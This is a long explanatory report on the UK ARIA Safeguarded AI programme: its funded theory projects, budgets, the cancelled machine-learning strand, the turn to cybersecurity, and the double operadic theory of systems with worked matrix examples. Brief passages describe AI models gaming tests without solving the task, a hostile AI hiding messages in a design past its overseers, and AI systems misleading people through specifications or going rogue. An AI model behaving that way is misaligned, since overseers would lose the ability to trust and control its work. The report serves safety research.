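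Omohundro answered Dickson that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has models grounded in it. Others discussing Dickson's post doubted that these models are grounded in physics. One argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Scientists usually connect levels of description with approximations made for a particular purpose and with measurements at the higher level. This is a serious problem for compositional world models, because they need sound abstractions between levels, and practitioners mostly lack them. A grid is an easier case because engineers can start from measurements of the equipment.

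Side effects are harder to rule out. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but the program might still send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. One participant pointed out that a proof against this would need a model of that server and of everything else the program might reach, and that proving a piece of synthetic DNA harmless would be harder still. Omohundro replied that his narrower aim was to design software, cryptography and hardware that attackers provably cannot break. That would be valuable, but it would protect only the systems that people have redesigned.

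Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people by listing what people might do without giving probabilities, as the island's model does for the factory. This works on a grid because a fuse limits how much power a household can draw. A commenter under Ammann's reply asked how anyone could do the same for human psychology, to guarantee that an AI system does not exploit it. A model in which people might believe anything they read would be sound, but then no system that talks to people could get that guarantee.

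A reader of the 2022 post had noticed the same difficulty. The set of models must be broad enough that a hidden danger appears in at least one, and narrow enough that some useful controller still passes. The reader thought a small example should be able to show that a set can meet both conditions, and reported that davidad agreed and planned to produce one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people may not be able to read such a model. A guarantee also has to cover every route to harm, whereas an attacker needs to foresee only one. Their better reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

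Dickson thought most proponents were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed out that the paper allows specifications that tolerate a stated probability of harm. Dickson also expected any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replied that short guarantees can be enough. With a reliable backup, the verifier may only have to check a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still recover.

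In another comment on Ammann's post, a critic called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and said a monitor would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. The objection to the monitor is unfair, because the monitor tests assumptions that the proof has to take for granted. Whether useful sound approximations are feasible is an empirical question, and neither side had an example that could settle it for a system as complicated as a national grid.

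### Cost and time

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, thought the approach depended on far too much scientific progress. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said one type of proposal required something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thought it could not compete as a replacement for generally capable AI.

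The thesis avoids the first problem by choosing applications, such as grids and supply chains, where scientists already understand the main processes and small errors do not ruin predictions. On cost, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers have to repeat safety tests for every new AI system, whereas one world model and one specification can serve many systems. This is true only while the model stays correct. One of the problems listed in the thesis is keeping grid models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels, and each update could require new proofs.

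Dalrymple also tried to show that competing developers could afford the slower route. In his model, two developers each choose between safe designs and mainstream AI. Mainstream AI ends in disaster half the time, and safe designs 0.6% of the time. For ten years, safe designs also yield only about 17% of the economic value of mainstream AI. On a scale where disaster is worth 0 and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1, a developer can expect:

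| | Rival chooses safe designs | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses safe designs | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so mutual caution and a race are both stable outcomes. Dalrymple chose the 50% figure for disaster as the least confident assumption available, not as an estimate. He also shows that with a low enough figure the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both developers choose mainstream AI.

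The thesis allowed up to fifteen years for AI with guarantees to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI, but a reader of the 2022 post expected AI to surpass people within five. A commenter on Ammann's post argued that most of the proposals would not work until AI was so capable that the plan no longer mattered. Ammann answers that progress in AI will also help people build models and check proofs, and that the approach should be one of several. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could become expert at finding proofs while learning little about the outside world. Their argument relies on such tools arriving before AI systems that are too dangerous to use without them.

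The sceptical commenter still thought parts of the plan were worth saving, especially using AI to improve software security. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme later turned towards mathematical tools and cybersecurity because frontier AI was advancing rapidly.

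## The Safeguarded AI programme: whom it funded and how it changed

On 11 April 2024, Dalrymple opened the ARIA programme's first call for applications, for the mathematical theory strand, TA1.1. He began with theory because most of his plan depended on its progress. Applicants had less than seven weeks to submit a full proposal.

### What the theory call asked for

Dalrymple wanted formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, neural network controllers and certificates. His precedent was a 1970 paper by the computer scientist Edgar Codd, which described a database as a set of tables with exact rules for combining them. That paper led to SQL, the language most business databases use. Dalrymple hoped the new languages would do for uncertain knowledge what Codd's paper had done for data. A single lead author would eventually define them in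 one document about as long as a dissertation.

Dalrymple thought part of the problem was that mathematical modellers work in groups that don't know one another's concepts. Applicants didn't have to design a whole language, but each had to pick one question whose answer might well determine the best plan, and state it so precisely that a computer could in principle check the answer. They also had to compare two or three ways to answer it, and explain how the work differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money.

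The finished language had to join models in three ways, all of which are needed to model the imaginary island with a wind farm, a factory and a battery. The battery's model has to switch between modes because the battery obeys different equations when charging and discharging. The factory and the grid run at the same time, so their models have to be consistent about how much power flows through the cable between them. The wind farm's model takes numbers from a weather model as inputs. For the first two, Dalrymple suggested category-theoretic constructions called lax colimits and lax limits. These join pieces without requiring an exact match, as long as a specified arrow relates the pieces where they meet.

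He also wanted to be able to look inside a neural network with 100 million parameters, which many tools would treat as a black box. If an engineer changed one component of a system, only the affected part of the certificate should need reworking.

At least six of the eleven themes that Dalrymple said he would welcome come from category theory, including string diagrams and categorical systems theory. He was open to other approaches, but did not expect to fund any that fit poorly with probabilistic or causal modelling. He wanted people who could explain the more arcane mathematics to engineers. Apart from small experiments, he did not want software yet.

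Twice a year, the winners would rate one another in a confidential survey. Dalrymple wanted to use the ratings to estimate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a member adds to a group over every order in which the members could have joined. If two teams' results are valuable only in combination, each team gets half the credit, and a team whose results nobody needs gets none. The ratings give only a rough estimate of this value, and teams may favour one that works in a formalism they already use.

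### The 22 projects

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards but made 22. The table sorts them by approach, based on ARIA's descriptions, and shows which ones ARIA had marked as closed on its programme page by 6 November 2025.

| Approach | Leader | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical systems theory | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | auditable models of an AI system's surroundings | active |
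| | Matteo Capucci, independent | relating different specification languages | active |
| | Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn | Petri nets that switch between modes | active |
| Categorical probability and logic | Sam Staton, Oxford | imprecise probability, random dynamics, version control | active |
| | Ohad Kammar, Edinburgh | a calculus for random processes | closed |
| | Fabio Zanasi, University College London | string diagrams for random processes | closed |
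| | Pawel Sobocinski, Tallinn | string diagrams for probabilistic specifications | active |
| | Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell | reasoning about randomised, concurrent programs | closed |
| | Filippo Bonchi, Pisa | measuring how differently two systems behave | active |
| | Alex Kavvos, Bristol | logics for systems that change state | active |
| | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | a type theory for programming with categories | closed |
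| | Nicola Gambino, Manchester | profunctors, a generalisation of functors | active |
| | David Corfield, independent | philosophy using applied category theory | active |
| Verification without category theory | Alessandro Abate, Oxford | certificates for AI agents | active |
| | Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham | certificates for requirements over time | active |
| | Radu Calinescu, York | a common framework for checking random models | active |
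| | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Southampton and Heriot-Watt, and Robert Atkey, Strathclyde | a logic linking requirements for neural networks and for physical systems | active |
| | Nobuko Yoshida, Oxford | communication protocols for autonomous components | closed |
| | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, Kent | types that bound the cost of probabilistic programs | active |
| | Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg Ltd | faster calculations for verifying neural networks | closed |
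| Agent foundations | Vanessa Kosoy, Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience | learning theory for safe AI | closed |
| | Fernando Rosas, Sussex | the right level of detail for world models | active |

By this count, 13 of the 22 projects rely on category theory, though a few could be classified differently. For example, Silva combined a logic for programs with string diagrams. Komendantskaya and Atkey's team includes Capucci, but ARIA's description of their project does not mention category theory.

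Zanasi's project shows what a categorical approach might offer. He wanted a set of rules for redrawing string diagrams of random processes that was complete, meaning that whenever two diagrams describe the same process, the rules can turn one into the other. For example, tossing a fair coin and then swapping heads and tails is the same process as tossing the coin alone, and a program with a complete set of rules could establish this by redrawing the diagram.

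Giacobbe's certificates give guarantees without category theory. A supermartingale certificate assigns a number to every state of a system, and this number never rises on average from one step to the next. Suppose the number is never negative, starts at 0.01, and is at least 1 in every state where the island has a blackout. Then the probability of ever having a blackout is at most 1%, because a higher probability would push the average above 0.01. Giacobbe wanted to extend these certificates to temporal logic, a language for requirements over time, such as "after every outage the power comes back".

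Kosoy's project is the clearest case of agent foundations. She and her team proposed a mathematical theory of learning that would apply to AI systems at or above human level. Part of it concerns learners whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. One such hypothesis might be that the wind never drops two nights running, which leaves everything about the factory open. An agent smaller than its world can hold such a hypothesis. The team also wanted bounds on regret, which is how much worse a learner does than if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Rosas appears beside her in the table because he is looking for the variables and the level of detail that a world model needs, which is the abstraction problem again, although ARIA does not label his project as agent foundations.

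### The money

Theory received a small part of the programme's £59 million. Dalrymple planned up to £3.5 million for the first year, an average of at most £159,000 for each of the 22 projects, and estimated £1.9 million for a second. ARIA's list of winners gives no amounts, but the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* gives three: £682,000 for Staton's work on categorical probability, £234,000 for Abate's certificates and £85,000 for Yoshida's protocols. The university first put Staton's award at £480,000 and corrected the figure in January 2025. His team of nine is the largest in the strand. At the exchange rates of the time, his award exceeded the $779,000 in published grants that Topos had received from safety philanthropists since 2019.

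ARIA set aside much more for building and using what the theorists designed. The planned sums for later strands come from ARIA's calls for software teams and for the machine-learning strand, and from a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The cybersecurity figure comes from ARIA's current programme page.

| Strand | Planned or announced sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m for the first year, £1.9m for the second | 22 projects in the first year |
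| Software and user interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 teams expected |
| Social, legal and political questions | £3.4m | teams of social scientists and lawyers |
| Machine learning | £18m | one non-profit (cancelled in 2025) |
| Cybersecurity | £22m | 8 projects (2026) |

These sums total £63 million. They exclude funding for the nine teams that ARIA chose for the original applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Since ARIA moved the cancelled £18 million to other work in the programme, some strands must have received less than their calls announced, unless ARIA added money.

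The UK government also funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute runs. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces 60 grants from more than 800 applications and reports a total of £27 million, with ARIA among the backers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates these first awards to 20 February 2026. Dalrymple planned to spend £5.4 million, a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, on two years of theory in a much narrower subject.

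The institute lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it supports, and describes three of the projects. One team is building an AI system that judges how reliable its information is, another applies the economics of rules and incentives, and a third is trying to make the results of training more predictable. None of the three descriptions mentions category theory, but they don't show whether any of the other 57 projects use it.

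### Topos UK and the Glasgow lab

Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch wrote the proposal for Myers's project at the Topos Institute in Berkeley. *Category Theorists in AI* reported in February 2025 that when ARIA funded the project, the three began moving to the UK to work with Tim Hosgood, Xiaoyan Li and others at Topos UK, the institute's second branch. Lynch also joined Staton's team at Oxford, so the two largest groups of category theorists in the strand shared a member.

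The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (Glaive) is a non-profit company that applies category theory to checking AI systems. Jules Hedges and Neil Ghani worked there with Master, Mihejevs and two others. In most existing programming languages, a programmer can label something a functor, but the compiler cannot check that it preserves composition. For its ARIA project, the lab wanted a language that could state and enforce such conditions, and planned to use it to prove theorems that the rest of the programme would need.

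The winners had to meet every quarter to look for connections between their projects. When a mathematician asked Corfield what working with ARIA was like, he said it had largely been "the great fun of getting together with loads of category-theoretic minded people". He had been learning about the semantics of programming languages while reserving some time for the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of inference. Dalrymple had planned the first year as an exploration, and such conversations were part of its purpose, though they were far from producing a certificate for a power grid.

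### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand

The programme's researchers met in Bristol and later in Edinburgh during 2025. Between the two meetings, the plan changed.

In the machine-learning strand, one non-profit was to receive £18 million to train AI systems that could write world models and find proofs in the new languages. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, which were due on 1 October 2025. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the teams. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, he recalls that he had not thought of stopping the selection so late until the agency's chief technology officer suggested it. They called the chief executive, who agreed.

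He gave the speed of AI progress as the reason. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, showed the same. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to buy. ARIA would instead spend more on the tools and extend them beyond controlling machines such as power grids, to also cover software, computer chips, groups of AI agents that people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge.

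This plan has a weakness, because no general-purpose model has been trained in a language that a few dozen researchers are still inventing. Dalrymple responded by giving the tools away, hoping that AI companies would train models on them. Companies often train models to write programs that pass a set of tests, and a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. A small, trusted proof checker is harder to cheat, because it accepts a program only if the program is proved to meet its specification for every input. This gives companies a reason to use the tools, but a model can still be rewarded for a bad program if the specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification omits the requirement that a firewall let legitimate traffic through, a firewall that blocks everything will pass.

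### Two accounts of what happened to the theory teams

Baez gave a blunter account a week before ARIA published its interview. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, he reported that 60 people, many of them category theorists, were spending a week in Edinburgh discussing the programme. Myers had been supposed to integrate the formalisms of many separate teams, which Baez thought would be a huge job. But "all but a few teams" had recently been cut off from the main project and could now do whatever they wanted. The main project now consisted of a general framework for building systems from parts, a software core for programming with categories, and some example applications.

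Dalrymple mentions nothing like this in ARIA's interview, where he talks only about ending the machine-learning strand and broadening the tools. ARIA's list of projects also seems at first sight to contradict Baez, since it showed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active two weeks before his post and still showed the same 15 as active in August 2026.

The two accounts are compatible, because a team can keep its grant after the main project stops depending on its results. Baez's remark that the teams could do whatever they wanted fits this reading better than it fits a mass dismissal. The labels on ARIA's page also do not show who belonged to the main project. ARIA had closed the project at Master's lab, yet Baez names her as the builder of one of the remaining applications.

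The seven closures may have had causes other than the pivot. Dalrymple had warned in April 2024 that the first grants would end in September 2025, that existing teams would have to apply again, and that a smaller second phase would concentrate on a single solution. ARIA's page gives no reasons for closing individual projects. All three projects in categorical systems theory continued, compared with six of the ten in categorical probability and logic. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with Baez's account of a programme that had settled on one framework.

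Baez's post is good evidence that the programme had stopped trying to integrate everyone's formalism, since he knew several of the people involved and had talked to some of them. It is weaker evidence about exactly who was included or excluded, because he was not part of the project, apologised for any errors, and planned to speak to Myers only the next day.

### The turn to cybersecurity and a new director

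Dalrymple had told ARIA's interviewer that he wanted to begin with a provably secure firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall would protect the connection between two such sites. He said he chose this kind of application partly because he now expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to make a difference sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. As AI systems carry out longer and more complex research on their own, he also wanted tools that let people supervise this research effectively and that the AI systems can extend themselves.

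Dalrymple also had a precedent. A decade earlier, the US defence research agency DARPA had funded formally verified software for vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software held up against teams of hired attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who ran that project, has since become ARIA's chief executive. At the time, the work of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, but Dalrymple thought AI could greatly reduce that work.

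In early 2026 ARIA redirected the applications strand as well. It cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round finish. ARIA said it might extend a few projects that had made exceptional progress. One first-round team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

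ARIA had originally wanted to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI that would be much safer than a general chat service. The agency's explanation shows that this plan relied heavily on the assumption that AI companies might refrain from making high-risk models openly available, which would have left an opportunity for a safer alternative. By 2026 ARIA considered that assumption false.

Cybersecurity avoids some of the hardest objections to guaranteed safe AI. To verify a firewall, engineers need models of the software, the chip and the attacker's powers, and they have exact designs for the first two. They don't need a model of the weather or human psychology. Success with firewalls would therefore be little evidence that anyone can model the wider world well enough. It would also be a weaker test of category theory, which is most useful for connecting models from different fields. Engineers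 had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system used in the DARPA project, by 2009.

Around the same time, Dalrymple decided to become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. She had been its technical specialist since before it began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it alongside him. ARIA said the change would not affect the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

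### The second thesis

In the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to tooling and gives a second reason for the change of course. The original plan was to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper, but Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software and hardware.

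Ammann still bets on the mathematics, which she describes as "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". She argues that electronic circuits, Petri nets, string diagrams and program syntax trees are all diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning objects related under specific rules, so a single framework can represent them all. A common notation does not make safety compositional, so more will depend on the library of results about what does compose, which she also promises.

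The ambitions for the theory are broader than before. Ammann wants models whose states need not be finite or discrete, whose behaviour can be random or unspecified, and whose uncertainty can be probabilistic or Knightian. Her example of a specification is again a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, a comparison that still fails for a grid controller.

Ammann is more cautious about what proofs can do when AI helps to write everything. If AI systems produce both the software and the proofs, people still have to trust mostly the specifications and assumptions. Somebody has to read those carefully, and ARIA is funding new ways to help people do so. Ammann also says that the benefit from AI depends on how reliable and aligned the systems are, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. Under the original plan, nobody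 would have to trust the AI system that produced a certificate. That is still true of checking a proof, but an AI system that helps to write the specification can mislead people in ways a proof checker will not detect.

By then ARIA had committed all the money for tooling, including theory. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects any further funding calls to be for applications.

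### Dalrymple changes his mind

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said that everything he did from 2022 until 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe method for using AI and that international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible.

Dalrymple points to a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He argues that China's leaders have reason to believe the effort will work, whether or not it does, and so have little incentive to agree to a general slowdown. The report appeared after ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning strand, so it cannot explain that decision. Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could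 agree to restrict public access to the most capable models, because both could keep competing under such an agreement. He also accepts that a serious accident might serve as a warning and revive the case for stopping.

He remains confident in the method on technical grounds, within limits. An AI system would work inside a secure container and have to prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. If people asked for a protective mask and several designs met their requirements, a hostile system could choose one with a message hidden in its engraving. People would therefore add tiebreakers, perhaps 50 of them, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one design remained. He estimates that people could write such specifications for tasks that generate between 5% and 12% of GDP. That would be a large market, but much smaller than the one open to unrestricted AI,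 so he doubts that companies would accept the limits voluntarily.

He now expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be aligned with people. The aligned systems could defend everyone else if they cooperated, but he thinks they can cooperate effectively only if they can prove things to one another, which the programme's tools would let them do. This new plan depends on many systems being aligned, which a proof about a piece of software cannot establish. Ammann's thesis treats that condition as something to keep monitoring.

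The programme's leaders still want the categorical mathematics, but no longer for the reason ARIA first gave for funding it. In 2024 it was supposed to support a gatekeeper for the world's most powerful AI. Ammann now wants it for secure infrastructure, and Dalrymple for a coalition of AI systems. This may mean that a general theory of models is useful under many assumptions about the future. It also makes it harder to show that the funding failed, because people can always find another purpose for a theory that nobody has yet used for the first one.

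Dalrymple told his interviewer that the programme had mostly funded theory so far, and that it had nothing for outsiders to try yet in world modelling. He thought the programme was on schedule to have some useful tools by the end of 2027.

### The cybersecurity awards

By November 2026, before those tools were ready, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million, about four times what Dalrymple had planned for two years of theory. Their targets range from containers for AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to Ammann's thesis, teams in this strand apply current methods to real problems, while the theory and software teams pursue longer-term work with less certain results.

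On 4 September 2026 ARIA opened a further call on the same subject, with no final closing date. Successful applicants will build security software in eight-week cycles, using AI to help write machine-checkable proofs. A separate team will then attack each system, because a proof covers only the threats its authors thought to include. ARIA was due to tell the first applicants on 30 November whether they had won.

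## The double operadic theory of systems and its software

By late 2025 Safeguarded AI had settled on one general framework for building systems from parts, the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). Libkind and Myers (2025) set it out in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, with funding from ARIA. They define a systems theory as a full set of answers to questions such as what counts as a system, how systems connect, and when one system simplifies another. They do not define "system" itself. Scientists use the word for differential equations, automata, circuit diagrams and much else, and Libkind and Myers see no need for them to agree on one meaning.

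In *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers gives such a framework three tasks: designing complex systems, analysing what they do, and both specifying what they should do and checking that they comply. Safeguarded AI most needs the third, which depends on the other two.

### Four ingredients

A smoke detector and the diesel fire pump it starts illustrate how the theory works. Each has an interface that carries everything passing between it and its surroundings. The detector receives one signal (smoke or no smoke) and sends another (call or no call). The pump receives the call and shows whether it is running.

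A wiring connects interfaces. Here it carries the detector's outgoing signal to the pump. It refers only to the interfaces, so it would work for any detector and pump with the same signals. The third ingredient is the systems themselves, in this case a particular detector and pump. Putting them into the wiring produces a new system with its own interface, whose input is smoke and whose output is the state of the pump.

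The fourth ingredient is a map from one system to another, used to compare them. Suppose a detailed model of the pump records which of two fuel tanks is in use, and a simpler model leaves this out. A map sends both "running on tank A" and "running on tank B" to "running". As with Wentworth's pot of water, simplifying before the system takes a step must give the same result as simplifying afterward. Merging "idle" with "disabled for maintenance" would break this rule, because an idle pump starts when called and a disabled one does not.

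Category theorists already had two good ways to build systems. They could use a monoidal category, whose arrows are the boxes of a string diagram, or an operad, which is like a category except that an arrow can have several inputs. In an operad, a single arrow can lead from the interfaces of the detector and the pump to the interface of the whole installation. Neither approach included maps between systems, so neither could represent one model as a simplification of another.

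### One arrow to connect, another to compare

Libkind and Myers put both relations into a double category, which has two kinds of arrow between the same objects. Here the objects are interfaces, the horizontal arrows are wirings, and the vertical arrows compare one interface with another. A system is also a horizontal arrow, from a dummy starting point to its interface.

A square records that a comparison and a connection, the two kinds of arrow, are compatible, and squares can be joined edge to edge. If the simple pump is a legitimate simplification of the detailed one, joining squares shows that the detector with the simple pump is a legitimate simplification of the detector with the detailed pump, so the whole installation doesn't need to be checked again.

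Maps can describe a system's behavior as well as simplify it. A steady state of the pump, in which it does not change while its input is constant, is a map into the pump from a machine with only one state. A trajectory is a map into the pump from a clock. Some stability proofs are also maps. Libkind and Myers need to compare interfaces as well as systems because the one-state machine has a simpler interface than the pump. An earlier extension of operads, by Baez and others, compared only systems with identical interfaces. Kenny Courser's doctoral thesis removed that limit, but split every interface into inputs and outputs and made the wiring harder to see.

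The name is slightly misleading, because the formal definition uses "symmetric monoidal loose right modules" instead of double operads. The modules are easier to construct. Libkind and Myers only conjecture exactly how they are related to double operads, but say that their constructions are enough to produce the double operadic version.

### Machines, shared variables and Petri nets

The definition is general enough to say little by itself. Most of the useful work is in what Libkind and Myers call doctrines, which are recipes for producing a whole systems theory from a few mathematical ingredients. Three of them cover much of applied category theory:

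| | Machines | Systems that share variables | Petri nets and similar diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | possible inputs and outputs | variables visible from outside | parts of the diagram marked as ports |
| Wiring | lenses, which carry outputs to inputs | a list of variables that must be equal | a list of ports to glue together |
| System | states, with rules for the next state and the output | all combinations of values that can occur | a diagram |

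The detector and the pump, whose next states are certain, belong in the first column. The same recipe also produces theories of machines with several possible next states, or with a probability for each, and some translations between these theories. For example, a machine whose next state is certain can be treated as a random one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The recipe guarantees that this translation respects composition, as a functor does.

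Electrical circuits fit the second column better. A 2-ohm resistor allows every combination of voltage and current in which the voltage is twice the current, and an ideal 6-volt battery allows every combination in which the voltage is 6. When connected, they share both variables, so the only combination left is 6 volts and 3 amps. Neither part sends the other an input. The control theorist Jan Willems based his approach to systems on this idea, and Libkind and Myers use the same doctrine for parts of classical mechanics.

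A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that consume and produce them. In one net, a transition might turn a frame and two wheels into a bicycle. In another, a sale might consume a bicycle and produce a payment. Gluing the two "bicycle" places together gives one model of the business. *Composing “flavoured” Petri nets* (Myers, 2025) describes a doctrine that covers several variants of Petri nets. One well-known variant is the coloured Petri net, in which each token carries data, such as the size of a bicycle.

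*Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, August 2026) also applied the framework to hyperdoctrines, the structures that category theorists use to study logic.

### Counting steady states

Spivak (2015), in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic*, showed how to find the steady states of a large system from those of its parts. This older result best illustrates what such a theory can offer, and it came from work that the US Air Force, the Navy and NASA supported.

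Write 0 for no smoke, no call and a stopped pump, and 1 for smoke, a call and a running pump. Suppose the machines follow these rules:

| Machine | State | Output | Next state if input is 0 | Next state if input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | clear | 0 | clear | tripped |
| | tripped | 1 | clear | tripped |
| | stuck | 1 | stuck | stuck |
| Pump | idle | 0 | idle | running |
| | disabled | 0 | disabled | disabled |
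| | running | 1 | idle | running |

For each machine, make a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each output. The entry in row i and column o is the number of states that stay the same under input i and have output o. If there is no smoke, a clear detector stays clear and sends 0, while a stuck one stays stuck and sends 1, so the detector's first row is 1, 1. If there is smoke, the tripped and stuck states both persist and both send 1. The full matrices are

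detector = [[1, 1], [0, 2]] and pump = [[2, 0], [1, 1]].

Connecting the detector to the pump multiplies the matrices:

[[1, 1], [0, 2]] × [[2, 0], [1, 1]] = [[3, 1], [2, 2]].

The top left entry, for example, is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. Listing the states shows what each number counts:

| | Pump stopped | Pump running |
|---|---|---|
| No smoke | 3: clear and idle; clear and disabled; stuck and disabled | 1: stuck and running |
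| Smoke | 2: tripped and disabled; stuck and disabled | 2: tripped and running; stuck and running |

The method works because nothing on the wire changes in a steady state. A pair of states is steady exactly when the first machine is steady with some output k and the second is steady with k as its input. For each k, any such state of the first machine can go with any such state of the second, so the numbers multiply. Adding over all k gives the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices:

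M(i, o) = Σₖ M₁(i, k) × M₂(k, o).

In DOTS, two maps from the same one-state machine combine into a map to the whole installation if they agree on the wire between the parts.

Now suppose somebody installs the pump where its exhaust reaches the detector. There is no fire, so the detector senses smoke exactly when the pump is running. The output now feeds back into the input, so only the steady states in which the two are equal remain. The number of these states is the trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 3 + 2 = 5. In one of the five, "tripped and running", the pump keeps running because its own exhaust keeps the detector tripped. Nothing is broken in that state, and the problem would not appear in either machine by itself.

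Spivak proved that this works for any arrangement of machines. Placing machines side by side corresponds to the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Closing only some of the loops corresponds to a partial trace. He also gave versions for continuous systems, where the matrix entries list or measure the steady states instead of counting them.

A chain of 20 machines with three states each has about 3.5 billion combined states, but if each wire carries only 0 or 1, nineteen multiplications of small matrices are enough to count the steady ones. The matrices are small because the connections between machines carry few possible values. If 20 such wires ran between two machines, the matrices would need about a million rows or columns.

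### What does not compose so neatly

The loop of detector and pump has nine combined states. Five are steady, two soon lead to a steady state, and the remaining two lead to each other. If the detector is clear while the pump runs, the pump receives no call and stops, just as the exhaust trips the detector. At the next step the detector clears and the pump starts again, and this repeats forever.

The matrices do not determine whether this cycle exists. A detector that goes straight from "clear" to "stuck" when it senses smoke has the same matrix as the original. Swapping it in leaves the loop with five steady states but removes the cycle.

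One remedy is to label the rows and columns with signals that repeat every two steps (00, 01, 10 and 11) instead of constant signals. The trace of the product of the new matrices is 7 for the original installation, counting its five steady states and the two states in the cycle, but still 5 for its replacement. However, signals that repeat every ten steps would need 1,024 rows. Libkind and Myers plan to study this choice of clock in general, and to prove that any feature of a system that can be described by maps into or out of it obeys some rule of composition.

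Some of these rules will be lax, which makes them weaker than Spivak's. Under a lax rule, the behaviours of the parts combine into behaviours of the whole, but the whole can also have others. Libkind and Myers accept this and suggest studying the difference.

Attractors, the sets of states that a system settles into, fall short of such a neat rule even when the parts are not connected. Tony Wehbe gave an example on the Topos Institute's blog in January 2026. Suppose the fish population in each of two separate ponds grows until the pond is full, following the equation

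dx/dt = x(1 − x),

where x is the population as a share of the maximum. For one pond, the attractors are the full pond, the whole range from 0 to 1, and the empty set, which always counts. Pairing them gives attractors for both ponds, such as "the first is full and the second is anything". But "at least one pond is full" is also an attractor, and it is not a pair of this kind.

Wehbe reports that unions of the pairs recover the missing attractors when time is continuous, but not always when it is discrete. He left the case of ponds that affect each other for later work. That case is the important one for safety, since an engineer usually wants to know where a connected system will end up.

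### The book-length thesis

Libkind and Myers presented their paper as the start of a series, and a much longer document was due in September 2026. Baez reported on Azimuth that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were supposed to write a 300-page "thesis" on how the whole setup works. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that it would give the theory needed to combine many types of mathematical model, at many scales, into one world model.

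It is unclear whether the thesis has appeared. No title on the Topos Institute's blog had announced it by 9 November 2026, and there seems to be no public copy, though ARIA or the researchers could have released it somewhere less visible. Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* describes an earlier open-access book on similar ideas, but that is a different work.

Dalrymple explains what the theory is for. He wants a world model that can support a proof, for example that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He says people often mistake a world model for a simulator, which would have to predict the weather years ahead. The proof would assume scientific laws, written in symbols that people can audit. A neural network could still help with the proof by proposing a solution to a difficult equation, since it is far easier to check how nearly a solution satisfies the equation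 than to find the solution.

Dalrymple thinks that checking the scientific assumptions could still take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, working with AI.

### What CatColab does

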